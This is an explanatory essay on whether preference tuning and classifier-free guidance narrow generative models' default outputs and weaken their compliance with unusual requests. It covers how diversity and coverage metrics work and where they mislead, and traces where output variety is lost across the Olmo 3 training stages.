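# Do preference tuning and guidance make AI models favour typical outputs and ignore unusual requests?

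## What is being asked, and how models are tuned and guided

Generative AI models produce text or images from a written request, called a prompt. Developers first train a model on a very large body of existing text or pictures, then adjust it so that people like the results better. They adjust language models through further training, much of it on people's preferences. Image models often get preference training too, and a technique called classifier-free guidance also pushes each picture closer to its prompt during generation. Preference tuning and guidance both tend to make outputs less varied, but evidence about variety alone cannot show whether they also make a model fail when a user explicitly asks for something unusual.

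Suppose a user repeatedly asks an image model for "a portrait", and later for "an underexposed, blurred portrait of an angry man". Every time, the model returns a smiling, well-lit face. This is a correct response to "a portrait", and the only problem is that it is always the same. This problem is called default collapse, which means that outputs concentrate on a few possibilities when the prompt leaves the choice open. When the model returns the same face for the longer prompt, it makes an error called an override, because it gives the typical output instead of the one the user explicitly asked for. The longer prompt is an atypical request, meaning an explicit request for an output that is rare in the training data or that raters usually score low. A model that reliably fulfils such requests has good steerability, the ability to produce a specified output or perspective when told to.

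### Why a narrow default does not settle the matter

Dierking, Shapira and Boehmer (2026), in *What Is Lost in Post-Training?*, make the same distinction for language models, between default collapse and steerability loss, and note that neither implies the other. A generative model has a different probability distribution for every prompt, so how often it draws a smile for "a portrait" doesn't determine how often it draws one for "an angry man". A model could draw one angry face in 100,000 by default and still draw one every time the prompt says "angry". It could also draw angry faces a fifth of the time by default and no more often when the prompt asks for them.

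Image models can have narrow defaults and still follow unusual requests, or have varied defaults and fail to follow specific ones. *DIMCIM* (Teotia, Ross and colleagues, 2025) tested four image models on everyday objects, using generic prompts and prompts that name one attribute. The models drew mostly wooden tables by default but could draw glass ones on request. Generic prompts produced both open and closed objects, yet most of the models could not reliably produce whichever one a prompt named. The two largest models had the narrowest defaults and complied best with prompts that named an attribute. The four models differed little in default variety (from 0.785 to 0.815, where 1 would be perfect balance), but ranking them by variety would nearly reverse their ranking by compliance.

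Dierking and colleagues trained text models to favour one side of value disputes, such as individualism against collectivism, and the models ended up with both narrow defaults and poor steerability. In *Spectrum Tuning*, Sorensen, Newman and colleagues (2025) compared base models, which have not been tuned for instructions or preferences, with instruction-tuned models from the same three families. The base models were generally easier to steer with descriptions and examples in the prompt, and tuning could also narrow the range of valid outputs a model produced. Each of the four combinations therefore has at least a rough real example.

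| Default | Steerability | The two portrait requests | A real counterpart |
|---|---|---|---|
| Narrow | Good | Always a smile for "a portrait"; the angry, blurred man on request | Wooden tables by default, glass on request (Teotia and colleagues) |
| Narrow | Poor | A smile both times | Models tuned hard towards one side of a value dispute (Dierking and colleagues) |
| Broad | Good | Many kinds of portrait; the angry, blurred man on request | Base models, relative to their instruction-tuned versions (Sorensen and colleagues) |
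| Broad | Poor | Many kinds of portrait, some of them angry; no reliable way to get the angry one | "Open" and "closed" objects (Teotia and colleagues) |

A developer may also want a narrow default. In *Task-Dependent Evaluation of LLM Output Homogenization*, Jain, Lanchantin and colleagues (2025) sort tasks into eight kinds by the sort of variation a user would find meaningful. The answer to "What is the largest Spanish-speaking country?" should not vary at all. A maths problem may be solved by different methods but should have the same answer each time, while a model asked for jokes should not always tell a knock-knock joke. They warn that a crude push for variety on an encyclopedia-style question could misrepresent history.

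Dierking and colleagues likewise consider a narrow default a useful fallback, as long as it gives way to context. For example, an assistant may suggest a recipe with meat until it learns that the user is vegan. Guo, Qian and colleagues (2025) argue in *Position* that, with pictures too, a system may reasonably follow general taste by default but has to yield once a user asks for something else.

### From base model to tuned model

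A language model writes one token at a time, a token being a word or a piece of one. In pretraining it learns to predict the next token across trillions of tokens of text, and its predictions multiply into a probability for any whole text $y$ that might follow a prompt $x$:

$$P(y \mid x) = \prod_t P(y_t \mid x, y_1, \dots, y_{t-1})$$

The result is a base model, in effect a distribution over possible continuations from which the software draws at random. It has no strong tendency to answer questions. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) gives the example of a base model that continues "What is the capital of France?" with more questions about capitals. But base models don't simply reflect the web, because their training data can include assistant-like text before any tuning begins. Olmo 3, a fully open family of models from the Allen Institute for AI, was pretrained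 on up to 5.9 trillion tokens, then trained on 100 billion tokens of selected material that deliberately included instructions and worked reasoning (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025).

The mode of a distribution is its most probable output or, more loosely, a cluster of similar and very probable outputs. The tail is made up of outputs that are individually improbable, though together they may hold a good share of the probability. In mode collapse, the tail and the lesser modes shrink until nearly every draw comes from one mode or a few. Default collapse is mode collapse under an open prompt. Coverage is the share of the valid outputs for a prompt that a model produces with usable probability. The definition says "usable" because language models rarely give a text a probability of exactly zero, but someone who draws ten samples will almost certainly not see an output that has a one-in-a-billion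 chance.

**Supervised fine-tuning** keeps the next-token objective but trains the model on prompts paired with good responses, and scores it only on the response. Lambert puts the 2022 InstructGPT recipe at about 10,000 examples and the 2024 Tülu 3 recipe at about a million. In *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026) count about 2.2 million for Olmo 3's instruct model, from sources that include several of OpenAI's GPT models. Dierking and colleagues point out that if each prompt has only one response, the model best meets the objective by giving that response a probability of one. This stage can therefore narrow a model's outputs before preference tuning begins.

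**Reward models and RLHF.** Reinforcement learning from human feedback combines three processes, in the account that Casper, Davies and colleagues (2023) give in *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*: collecting people's judgements of model outputs, fitting a reward model to those judgements, and optimising the language model against the reward model. The judgements are typically choices between two responses to one prompt. A reward model is usually a language model with an added final layer that outputs one number, $r(x,y)$, and the standard assumption, the Bradley-Terry model, turns score differences into choice probabilities:

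$$P(y_1 \text{ beats } y_2 \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

If $y_1$ scores one point higher, a rater would pick it about 73% of the time, and if it scores two points higher, about 88%. The score combines everything the raters cared about into one number. For pictures, that includes both how well the image matches the prompt and how good it looks in general. Guo and colleagues note that it is unclear how reward models weigh the two when they conflict.

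Reinforcement learning then has the model write responses, scores them, and shifts probability towards those with high scores. The usual objective contains a brake:

$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\,[r(x,y)] \;-\; \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi(\cdot \mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(\cdot \mid x)\big)$$

Here $\pi$ is the model in training and $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ the model it started from. The KL divergence measures how far apart they are: it is the average, over outputs of $\pi$, of the logarithm of the ratio between the two models' probabilities. The KL coefficient $\beta$ sets the price of moving away. A large $\beta$ keeps the tuned model near its starting point, and a small one leaves more room to chase reward. (Dierking and colleagues use the same letter for the inverse, so a large $\beta$ in their results means a weak brake.)

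**Direct preference optimisation**, or DPO, aims at the same objective without a separate reward model. For each pair of a chosen response $y_c$ and a rejected one $y_r$ it minimises

$$-\log \sigma\!\left(\beta \log \frac{\pi(y_c \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_c \mid x)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y_r \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_r \mid x)}\right)$$

This is the Bradley-Terry formula again, with the model's own change in log-probability in place of the reward. Training raises the probability of the chosen response relative to the rejected one. The preferences don't have to come from people. Karouzos and colleagues report that a GPT model judged some of the roughly 260,000 pairs for Olmo 3's instruct model.

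**Reinforcement learning with checkable rewards** replaces the reward model with a test that a program can run, such as whether a sum is right or a piece of code works. A common algorithm for this is group relative policy optimisation (GRPO). The model writes a group of responses to each prompt, the program scores them, and training raises the probability of responses that beat the group's average and lowers the probability of the rest. *WildTrace* (2026) describes a run on Olmo 3 with eight responses to a group. If all eight pass or all eight fail, none beats the average, and the prompt contributes nothing to the reward signal. *2 OLMo 2 Furious* (2025), the report on the previous generation, notes that switching to GRPO removed the need for a reward model at this stage for its 32-billion-parameter model. This method is not preference tuning, because the rewards don't depend on anyone's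 preferences. However, the final stage of Olmo 3 drops the KL penalty, which removes the explicit limit on how far the model drifts.

Olmo 3 is trained with supervised fine-tuning, then DPO, then reinforcement learning. Its developers also released variants that go straight from the base model to reinforcement learning, which makes the family useful for finding out at which stage variety disappears. Other recent recipes are more complicated. Lambert describes several whose developers trained nine or more specialist models and then merged their skills into one. A result about a single, separate stage may not apply to those recipes.

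### Diffusion models and guidance

Many image models are diffusion models or close relatives of them. During training, the developer adds random noise to captioned pictures, and the network learns to predict the noise. To make a new picture, the sampler starts from pure noise and removes a little at each step, using the prompt as an input. Different starting noise gives a different picture, so an image model also defines a distribution of outputs for every prompt. Developers can preference-tune these models too. For example, DanceFlux, one of the models that Guo and colleagues tested, is a version of the image model Flux Dev tuned by reinforcement learning on two scores, one for general aesthetics and one for how well the picture matches the prompt.

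Classifier-free guidance works at generation time, without changing the network's weights. At each step the network makes one prediction with the prompt and one without it. The sampler then moves beyond the prompted prediction, in the direction from the unprompted prediction to the prompted one. The guidance scale $\gamma$ sets how far it moves. At $\gamma = 1$ the sampler uses the prompted prediction unchanged, which amounts to no guidance. Because guidance pushes towards the prompt, it could plausibly both narrow the model's default outputs and improve compliance, and Teotia and colleagues saw both effects in the model on which they varied the scale.

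### What counts as an override

A model that answers the angry-man prompt with a smiling face may be overriding the request, or it may be unable to draw what was asked. A refusal is easy to distinguish from both because it produces no portrait. Inability is harder to rule out. If the model cannot draw a blurred, angry face under any prompt, tuning has suppressed nothing. Giving the same prompt to the model before tuning helps test this. When Guo and colleagues asked for angry faces, an automatic scorer gave the tuned model, DanceFlux, 0.27 for the requested emotion and the original, Flux Dev, 0.51. Inability in the original model does not explain that drop. Flux Dev had probably already had some aesthetic tuning, so the comparison may understate the full effect.

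A model that misreads a prompt can also appear to override it. All four models Teotia and colleagues tested added pillows and blankets when prompted for beds without them. The models may have defaulted to the typical picture of a bed, but the word "without" is the more likely cause, because image models are known to handle negation badly. Prompting for "a bare mattress" would help to separate the two explanations. For the same reason, a fair test of the portrait model would use a prompt for a scowl rather than the phrase "not smiling".

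Tuning can also damage a model's ability to understand a request. Dierking and colleagues separate "won't" failures, where the model can identify the answer that fits the requested view but gives the other one, from "can't" failures, where it no longer identifies the fitting answer. Most of the failures they saw were "can't" failures, although the same models had been highly steerable before the one-sided training. So when a tuned model is unable to follow a request, the tuning itself may have caused the inability.

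The first question is whether tuning and guidance remove coverage, so that models in practice no longer produce some valid outputs. The second is whether they make models override atypical requests that the same models could otherwise fulfil. The third is whether, where both happen, the loss of coverage causes the overrides. This last question is the hardest, because a reward model that gives every dark or blurred picture a lower score could produce both effects without either causing the other. There is already one hint that one effect can be reduced without the other. Dierking and colleagues restored most of one model's steerability with a little extra training on recognising which answer fits which view, while its narrow default largely remained.

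## Measuring how much of the possible output a model covers

To find out whether tuning and guidance remove coverage, researchers first have to estimate it. Nobody can list every valid portrait or short story, so the estimate comes from samples, usually in six steps:

1. Choose prompts that have many valid answers. On "What is the capital of France?" every competent model would look collapsed.
2. Fix the sampling settings, such as the guidance scale of an image model or the temperature of a language model.
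3. Draw the same number of outputs, $n$, from each model for each prompt.
4. Discard the invalid outputs.
5. Compute one or more metrics for each prompt and average them over the prompts.
6. Compare the result with the base model's and, where one exists, with a set of human answers or real pictures.

Karouzos and colleagues drew 16 outputs per prompt, for about 500 prompts in most of their tasks. Sorensen and colleagues drew 100 outputs for each of 22 tasks whose answers a program could check. For open-ended chat answers, which no program can check, they had four people judge each output and counted it as valid if three accepted it. Pairs of judges agreed only 73% of the time, so step 4 adds some noise.

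The comparison with the base model also depends on how the prompt is written, because base models have no strong tendency to answer requests. When Sorensen and colleagues gave only a description of the task, base models produced an average of 5.8 different valid outputs in 100 draws, and their instruction-tuned versions produced 11.7. When they added three examples, the base models produced 44.2 and the tuned ones 20.7. Someone who tried only the description would conclude that tuning had widened the range.

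Quality scores can't replace these coverage measures, because a rater who sees outputs one at a time will give full marks to a model that always returns the same excellent picture. *Hacking Generative Perplexity* (2026) found that one popular automatic score for text tended to improve as the samples became more repetitive.

### Recall and coverage against real examples

Some metrics compare generated outputs with a reference set, typically real photographs. A neural network first turns each picture into an embedding, a list of numbers that places similar pictures close together. The embedded real pictures are $X_1, \dots, X_N$ and the generated ones are $Y_1, \dots, Y_M$. Each embedded picture is the centre of a sphere whose radius, $r_k$, is the distance to its $k$-th nearest neighbour in its own set.

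Kynkäänniemi, Karras and colleagues (2019), in *Improved Precision and Recall Metric for Assessing Generative Models*, defined recall as the share of real pictures that fall inside the sphere of at least one generated picture:

$$\text{recall} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathbf{1}\big[\,\exists j:\ \lVert X_i - Y_j\rVert \le r_k(Y_j)\,\big]$$

Naeem, Oh and colleagues (2020), in *Reliable Fidelity and Diversity Metrics for Generative Models*, put the spheres around the real pictures instead. Their metric, which they named coverage, is the share of real pictures with at least one generated picture inside their sphere:

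$$\text{coverage} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathbf{1}\big[\,\exists j:\ \lVert X_i - Y_j\rVert \le r_k(X_i)\,\big]$$

(This is narrower than coverage in the general sense. Below, "the coverage metric" means the formula.)

The formulas differ only in that recall uses the radius around each generated picture and the coverage metric uses the radius around each real one. A generated outlier has no close neighbours, so its sphere is huge and can include real pictures that look nothing like it. When Naeem and colleagues added such outliers to generated faces and bedrooms, recall rose by more than 11% for faces and 15% for bedrooms, while coverage rose by less than 2%.

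They also simulated something close to default collapse by starting with ten equally common modes and gradually shifting probability towards one of them. Recall hardly changed until that mode held about 90% of the samples, while the coverage metric fell steadily from the start. I think recall's result is defensible if the question is what a model can still produce, because all ten modes are still present when nine of them share the last 10% of samples. The coverage metric is more sensitive to how often each mode appears.

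The coverage metric can also fail to detect that a generated distribution is too narrow. Park and Kim (2023), in *Probabilistic Precision and Recall Towards Reliable Evaluation of Generative Models*, gradually widened a generated distribution that started out much narrower than the real one. As the spread rose from 0.2 to 1 on their scale, coverage stayed at 1 because every real sample already had a generated one inside its sphere. Beyond 1, coverage dropped to 0 because the generated samples no longer fell inside those spheres.

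Both metrics have a more basic weakness with atypical outputs because they average over the reference set. If 1% of the real pictures are of some unusual kind, a model that never produces that kind loses at most about 0.01 from its score. Both metrics also need large samples. Kynkäänniemi and colleagues used 50,000 pictures from each side with $k=3$, and Naeem and colleagues suggest 10,000 with $k=5$. At the latter settings, a perfect model should score about 0.97 on the coverage metric. By Naeem and colleagues' formula, it would score only about 0.38 with 1,000 generated pictures against 10,000 real ones.

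Recall and coverage can give different results for the same images. When Li, Liu and Kawaguchi (2026), in *Initialization is Half the Battle*, changed the starting noise of an image model, recall rose from 0.503 to 0.569 but coverage only from 0.596 to 0.597. Räisä, van Breugel and van der Schaar (2025), in *All Current Generative Fidelity and Diversity Metrics are Flawed*, put six such pairs of metrics through fourteen kinds of artificial test, and every metric failed many of them. They conclude that none is fit for absolute judgements about a model. *Enhanced Generative Model Evaluation with Clipped Density and Coverage* (2025) proposes a modified coverage metric in response. With the older metrics, comparing two models under identical settings is safer than interpreting a single score.

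### Metrics that need only the outputs

For most text prompts there is no reference set, and researchers measure how much the outputs differ from one another. The commonest measure is the mean pairwise distance. With $e_i$ as the embedding of output $i$ and similarity measured by the cosine of the angle between embeddings, it is

$$\bar d = \frac{2}{n(n-1)}\sum_{i<j}\big(1-\cos(e_i,e_j)\big)$$

Identical outputs score 0 and unrelated ones score about 1. Two equally common, unrelated kinds of output already give a score of about 0.5, and four give 0.75, so a model with twenty kinds scores almost the same as a model with fifty.

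The Vendi Score, which Friedman and Dieng (2022) introduced in *The Vendi Score*, avoids this by estimating an effective number of different outputs. It starts from a table $K$ of similarities, where $K_{ij}$ is 1 if outputs $i$ and $j$ are identical and 0 if they have nothing in common. Dividing the table by $n$ gives a matrix whose eigenvalues $\lambda_1, \dots, \lambda_n$ are never negative and add up to 1, so they behave like the shares of $n$ species in a population. The score is the exponential of their entropy, a formula borrowed from ecology:

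$$\text{Vendi} = \exp\Big(-\sum_{i=1}^{n} \lambda_i \log \lambda_i\Big)$$

Take four outputs, of which three are identical and the fourth is unrelated:

$$\frac{K}{4} = \frac{1}{4}\begin{pmatrix}1&1&1&0\\1&1&1&0\\1&1&1&0\\0&0&0&1\end{pmatrix}$$

The three identical outputs contribute one eigenvalue of 0.75, the fourth output contributes 0.25, and the other two eigenvalues are zero. The entropy is $-(0.75\log 0.75 + 0.25\log 0.25) \approx 0.562$, and $e^{0.562} \approx 1.75$. The sample therefore has about 1.75 effective outputs, fewer than the two kinds it contains, because one kind dominates. With two outputs of each kind, the score would be exactly 2.

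A plainer approach is to count. Sorensen and colleagues define yield as the number of distinct valid outputs in a fixed number of draws:

$$\text{yield} = n \times (\text{share of outputs that are valid}) \times (\text{share of valid outputs that are distinct})$$

Yield counts only usable variety, so it is a good measure for brainstorming or generating test data. But it gives an output that appears once in 100 draws as much weight as one that appears 95 times. The table gives all three metrics for samples of 100 valid outputs, assuming that outputs of the same kind are identical and outputs of different kinds are completely unrelated.

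| Sample of 100 outputs | Yield | Mean pairwise distance | Vendi Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95 of one kind and 5 one-offs | 6 | 0.10 | 1.3 |
| 2 kinds, 50 of each | 2 | 0.51 | 2 |
| 4 kinds, 25 of each | 4 | 0.76 | 4 |
| 20 kinds, 5 of each | 20 | 0.96 | 20 |
| 50 kinds, 2 of each | 50 | 0.99 | 50 |

Of the samples in the top two rows, the lopsided one ranks higher by yield because it has more kinds of output, while the even split ranks higher by the other two metrics.

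Su, Wegmann and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Data Diversity with Embeddings*, tested 21 embedding-based measures on sets of 10,000 Wikipedia sentences. They varied the number of topics, how evenly the sentences were spread over them and how far apart the topics were, then checked whether each measure ranked the sets correctly. They advise against the popular mean pairwise distance. They recommend Graph Entropy, which is computed from a network of links between the texts, as the first choice and the Vendi Score as the second. No measure tracked only one of the three properties, so a higher score does not by itself show which kind of variety has increased. Their sets were also much larger than 16 outputs and consisted of single sentences, and I don't know how well their ranking of the measures applies to a handful of long stories.

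### Matching a target distribution

Sometimes the aim is a particular mix of outputs. A model that simulates a survey in which 90% of people answered "yes" should say "yes" 90% of the time, and an even split would be more varied but wrong. Sorensen and colleagues measure this distributional alignment with the Jensen-Shannon divergence between the target $P$ and the model's distribution $Q$:

$$\mathrm{JS}(P,Q) = \tfrac{1}{2}D_{\mathrm{KL}}(P\,\|\,M) + \tfrac{1}{2}D_{\mathrm{KL}}(Q\,\|\,M), \qquad M = \tfrac{1}{2}(P+Q)$$

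The measure is 0 when the two distributions match and, with base-2 logarithms, 1 when they have no answer in common. For questions with a short list of possible answers, Sorensen and colleagues read the model's probability for each answer without sampling, then rescaled these probabilities to add up to 1. They separately report the total probability of the valid answers before rescaling. They call this "coverage" too, but it measures validity, since a model that always gives the same valid answer would score 100%.

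Alignment can only be measured against a known target, which most creative tasks lack. It is also insensitive to rare answers. If 1% of people chose an answer that the model never gives, the divergence is only 0.005 on a scale from 0 to 1.

### How many draws a claim about rare outputs needs

If an output has probability $p$, then $n$ independent draws all miss it with probability

$$(1-p)^n$$

An output with a probability of 1% has an 85% chance of not appearing in 16 draws, since $0.99^{16} \approx 0.85$. Even with 100 draws, the chance of not seeing it is 37%. It takes about 300 draws to have a 95% chance of seeing it at least once.

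An output's absence from a small sample is therefore weak evidence that the model rarely produces it. If an output doesn't appear in 16 draws, its true probability could still be as high as 17% (at 95% confidence). After 100 draws without it, the limit falls to about 3%. Showing that tuning made an output rarer takes far more draws. Detecting a fall from 1% to 0.5%, with 80% power at the 5% significance level, would take about 4,700 draws from each model for a single prompt.

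Sixteen draws can still show that the tail as a whole has shrunk. Suppose a base model gives one typical output 50% of the time and each of fifty others 1% of the time. About half of its draws will come from the tail, so if a tuned model returns the typical output 16 times out of 16, the tail has clearly shrunk. But the base model's 16 draws would include only about seven or eight of the fifty rarer outputs, so we couldn't tell from the samples which of the others the tuned model had lost.

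Pooling outputs across prompts helps measure rare traits. Drawing 16 outputs for each of 500 prompts gives 8,000 outputs, so a trait with a 1% rate should appear about 80 times. That is enough to show that unhappy endings, for example, have become rarer across stories in general, but not that they have disappeared for any one prompt. The Good-Turing estimate, a standard statistical tool, divides the number of outputs that appeared exactly once by the sample size $n$ to approximate the total probability of all outputs that have not appeared yet. If 30 of 100 outputs appeared exactly once, roughly 30% of the model's probability lies on outputs that the sample missed.

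Sample size also affects the metrics, so Vendi Scores from different sample sizes are not comparable. If every pair of outputs has a similarity of 0.7, the Vendi Score is 2.2 for four outputs, 3.9 for sixteen and 7.2 for a hundred. In their test on text prompts, Li and colleagues drew four images per prompt, so the score could not have exceeded 4. Ospanov and Farnia (2024), in *Do Vendi Scores Converge with Finite Samples?*, measured how many samples the score needs to settle on a large set of photographs. With cosine similarity and embeddings of 768 numbers, it had nearly settled at about 5,000 samples. With another common similarity function, it was still rising at 20,000.

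### Four ways to misread a score

Metrics that count distinct words or phrases register high variety when a model says the same thing in many different ways. This happened in the Olmo 3 study, where wording on story prompts became more varied while meaning narrowed. Exact-match counting has the same problem, since it treats "a red fox" and "a red fox." as different outputs. *Language of Thought Shapes Output Diversity in Large Language Models* (2026) instead uses a trained classifier to decide whether each new output is functionally equivalent to an earlier one, then divides the number of resulting groups by the number of outputs.

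Wrong answers to a maths problem can differ in endless ways, so a model that improves will often look less varied. Karouzos and colleagues therefore compute the mean pairwise distance twice, once over all outputs and once over only the correct ones, to check whether the correct answers have also become less varied. Keeping only correct answers creates a smaller problem, because it leaves the models with samples of different sizes. On a set of school maths questions, the base model had about 8.5 correct answers out of 16 and the tuned models about 15. Vendi Scores tend to rise with sample size, so comparing them on the correct answers alone favours the tuned models. Sampling until both models have the same number of correct answers fixes this.

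Judge models, which are language models asked to rate variety, can underestimate it. In *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment*, Slocum, Parker-Sartori and Hadfield-Menell (2025) found that a judge often rated low-quality outputs as less diverse in content and perspective.

**Temperature.** A language model's sampler usually raises each token's probability to the power $1/T$ and rescales, so a temperature $T$ below 1 makes likely tokens even more likely. Many samplers then apply top-p, which keeps the most probable tokens until their probabilities add up to $p$ and drops the rest. Karouzos and colleagues used $T = 0.6$ and $p = 0.95$ for every model. If a model gives one token a probability of 90% and another 10%, the temperature setting lowers the second to 2.5%, and top-p then removes it. The sampling settings, rather than tuning, have therefore ruled out a token that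 the model would otherwise have produced one time in ten.

Two models can't be compared fairly if only one runs at a low temperature. Using the same temperature for both solves this, but it can misrepresent normal use. Olmo 3's base model has a recommended temperature of 1.0, so testing both models at 0.6 isolates what training did to the weights but understates the variety that a user of the base model would normally get. Sorensen and colleagues repeated their yield test at eight temperatures from 0.5 to 10, so each model can be compared at its best setting as well as at a shared one.

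Every distance depends on the embedding model, which determines which outputs count as similar. Naeem and colleagues scored generated recordings of spoken digits, converted into pictures of the sound. The coverage metric was 0.020 with a network trained on ordinary photographs and 0.653 with a network of random, untrained weights. The higher score fitted the variety of digits in the recordings much better. For text, Su and colleagues found that mean pairwise distance tracked the number of topics reasonably well with one embedding model and poorly with two others. With an embedding model trained to represent writing style, it did not track topics at all.

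A result deserves more trust if it holds under several embeddings. *The Multilingual Artificial Hivemind* (2026) compared the similarity of models' answers with the similarity of people's answers in 13 languages. The models' answers were more alike in every language under three different embeddings, and also under a measure based on shared strings of four characters, which uses no embedding. The size of the gap varied between measures, so the direction of the finding is more reliable than its size. Few papers check their results against this many measures. *One Model, Many Modes* (2026) notes that there has been little discussion of whether embedding, phrase-count and judge-model metrics agree.

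It also matters how researchers validated a metric. *I've Seen How This Goes* (2026) distinguishes tests that use sets of texts people have labelled as more or less varied from tests that use the sampling temperature as the label. A metric could pass the temperature test by tracking randomness alone, without measuring differences that a reader would care about.

### Why open prompts cannot reveal an override

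Two image models can produce the same distribution of faces for the prompt "a portrait" even if one draws an angry man 95% of the time when asked for one and the other only 5%. Recall, the coverage metric, the Vendi Score, yield and any other function of those portraits therefore have the same expected value for both models at any sample size. The models differ in how they respond to requests for an angry man, which the test doesn't sample.

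Running the same metrics on unusual prompts would not fix this, because sixteen near-identical smiling faces and sixteen near-identical scowling ones both have a Vendi Score of about 1. The standard procedure even hides the failure. If the prompt asks for an angry man, a smiling face is invalid, and step 4 discards invalid outputs before anyone computes a metric.

What the question requires is a success rate for each explicit request $x$:

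$$\hat s(x) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \mathbf{1}\big[\,y_i \text{ has what } x \text{ asked for}\,\big]$$

Teotia and colleagues' image metrics, Does-It and Can-It, distinguish this kind of measurement from measures of default variety. The success rate has to be reported separately for each request, since a model that always honours nine requests and never the tenth would average 90%. It also has to be compared with the rate for the same model before tuning, or without guidance, because the model may have been unable to produce the output in the first place. The sample sizes are manageable because the prompt names the rare output, so a model that follows instructions should produce it most of the time. Fifty draws are enough to estimate a success rate to within about 14 percentage points.

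## How much variety tuning removes, and at which stage

Researchers noticed that tuning makes language models' outputs less varied before they knew which part of tuning was responsible. In *Understanding the Effects of RLHF on LLM Generalisation and Diversity*, Kirk, Mediratta and colleagues (2024) found that RLHF made a model's outputs more alike, both for a single prompt and across different prompts. The similarity across prompts matters more for unusual requests, because a model that ignores what a prompt asks for will give similar outputs to different prompts. However, a uniform writing style would also make those outputs more alike.

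Later studies reached different conclusions about which stage reduces variety. According to Karouzos and colleagues, one traced the loss in storytelling to DPO, another the loss in creative tasks to the reward step, and a third the loss in reasoning to supervised fine-tuning. Their own study follows one model family, Olmo 3, through every stage.

### Three routes from one base model

Karouzos and colleagues tested the Olmo 3 base model and twelve models derived from it along three training paths, all with 7 billion parameters.

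- The Think line (three models) starts with supervised fine-tuning on about 2.3 million worked reasoning examples, all written by two other models, QwQ-32B and DeepSeek-R1. DPO and reinforcement learning with checkable rewards follow.
- The Instruct line (three models) has the same three stages, but its fine-tuning data come from more sources and contain no reasoning traces.
- The RL-Zero line (six models) goes straight from the base model to reinforcement learning, with rewards for maths, code, following instructions or a general mixture.

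The 15 tasks included summaries, code, maths, stories and questions on which people's values differ. The main measure was the mean pairwise distance between the 16 outputs for each prompt. For the Think models, it covered the final answers but not the reasoning before them. The table shows how much of the base model's variety remained after each stage, averaged over the tasks.

| Line | After supervised fine-tuning | After DPO | After reinforcement learning |
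|---|---|---|---|
| Think | 38% | 34% | 38% |
| Instruct | 62% | 39% | 34% |
| RL-Zero | (no such stage) | (no such stage) | 93% |

The average Vendi Score fell from about 3.4 effective outputs to about 1.8, so sixteen answers from a finished Think or Instruct model have slightly less variety than two unrelated answers. The loss in normal use is probably a little larger, because the base model's average distance is about 14% higher at its own recommended settings.

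On average, DPO seems to have removed much of the variety in the Instruct line, but the amount depends heavily on the task. DPO removed 53 percentage points of the base model's variety on news summaries and 63 on predicting what a program will output. On stories it removed only 9 points, after supervised fine-tuning had removed 49. On PRISM, a set of conversations about contested values, DPO removed 11 points and supervised fine-tuning removed 65. For the open-ended requests where users would most want variety, most of the loss came before preference tuning began.

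This doesn't show that DPO is harmless, because a stage can only remove variety that earlier stages have left. The Think models entered DPO with 38% of the base model's variety and lost 4 points, while the Instruct models entered with 62% and lost 23. None of the 13 models went directly from the base model to DPO, so the study can't show how much DPO would remove by itself.

Reinforcement learning slightly increased the variety of the Think model's outputs and slightly reduced the variety of the Instruct model's. More than half of that average reduction came from one task, the school maths questions of GSM8K. The RL-Zero models kept 93% of the base model's variety, but most of them also behaved much like the base model. They answered 50% to 61% of the GSM8K questions correctly at the first attempt, compared with 56% for the base model and 93% for the finished Think model.

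Longer training on code rewards raised one RL-Zero model's first-attempt success on HumanEval, a set of programming problems, from under 20% to about 66%. Despite this large gain, its outputs as a whole stayed as varied as the base model's (0.439 against 0.411), although its correct programs varied less (0.071 against 0.123).

### Teacher models and reasoning traces

After supervised fine-tuning, the Think model's answers were less varied than the Instruct model's on 13 of the 15 tasks. Karouzos and colleagues attribute this to the Think model's two teacher models, which come from related training lineages and write similar answers, so a model trained to imitate them reproduces their narrow range. They advise developers who value variety to draw training examples from several dissimilar models.

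The two lines are hard to compare directly because the Instruct line doesn't start from the base model. Its supervised fine-tuning starts from the already narrowed Think model, so the 62% in the table reflects a steep loss and then a partial recovery. Training on the broader data restored a median of 40% of the variety that the first round had removed. I find this recovery more informative than the comparison, since it shows that further training can widen a narrowed model. But the number of teachers may not fully explain the recovery, because the two datasets differ in other ways and retraining a collapsed model may have its own effects. The broader data made little difference in the end, as both lines finished with 34% to 38% of the base model's variety.

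Reasoning before answering could also have caused the loss of variety. To test this, Karouzos and colleagues made the Think models answer directly by giving them an empty reasoning trace. They report that this restored no variety on any task and conclude that the loss is in the model's weights. Their figures support this for most tasks. On PRISM, for instance, the distance rose only from 0.091 to 0.102, far below the base model's 0.408.

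The results of the three summary tasks don't fit that conclusion. The table gives the mean distance between summaries and how often a judge model preferred the summary to a reference written in advance.

| Summary task | Base: distance | Think: distance | Think without reasoning: distance | Think: wins | Think without reasoning: wins |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reddit posts (TL;DR) | 0.353 | 0.161 | 0.323 | 38% | 13% |
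| News (CNN/DailyMail) | 0.279 | 0.091 | 0.220 | 98% | 50% |
| News (XSum) | 0.451 | 0.092 | 0.167 | 96% | 74% |

Variety rose on all three, and on Reddit posts it nearly returned to the base model's level. Quality dropped too, so some of the added variety is probably bad summaries. The experiment shows that removing the reasoning does not fix narrow outputs, though it may sometimes change them.

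### Fewer errors or fewer good answers

Part of the lost variety was only a loss of wrong answers. Karouzos and colleagues compared the loss among all outputs with the loss among correct ones on six tasks with checkable answers. On MBPP, a set of basic Python problems, the distance between all outputs fell by 0.202 from the base model to the finished Think model. Among correct programs it fell by 0.132, so 65% of the loss was real narrowing and the rest came from the model making fewer errors.

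They report that real narrowing accounts for 83% of the lost variety on IFEval, where each request includes a format rule that a program can check, and 38% on MBPP. The distances they list for the finished Think and Instruct models imply higher shares, 91% to 95% on IFEval and 62% to 65% on MBPP. They don't explain the difference, which may come from averaging over other checkpoints. By either calculation, most of the loss on IFEval is real narrowing. On HumanEval they report a share below 10%, so almost all of the lost variety there was in wrong programs.

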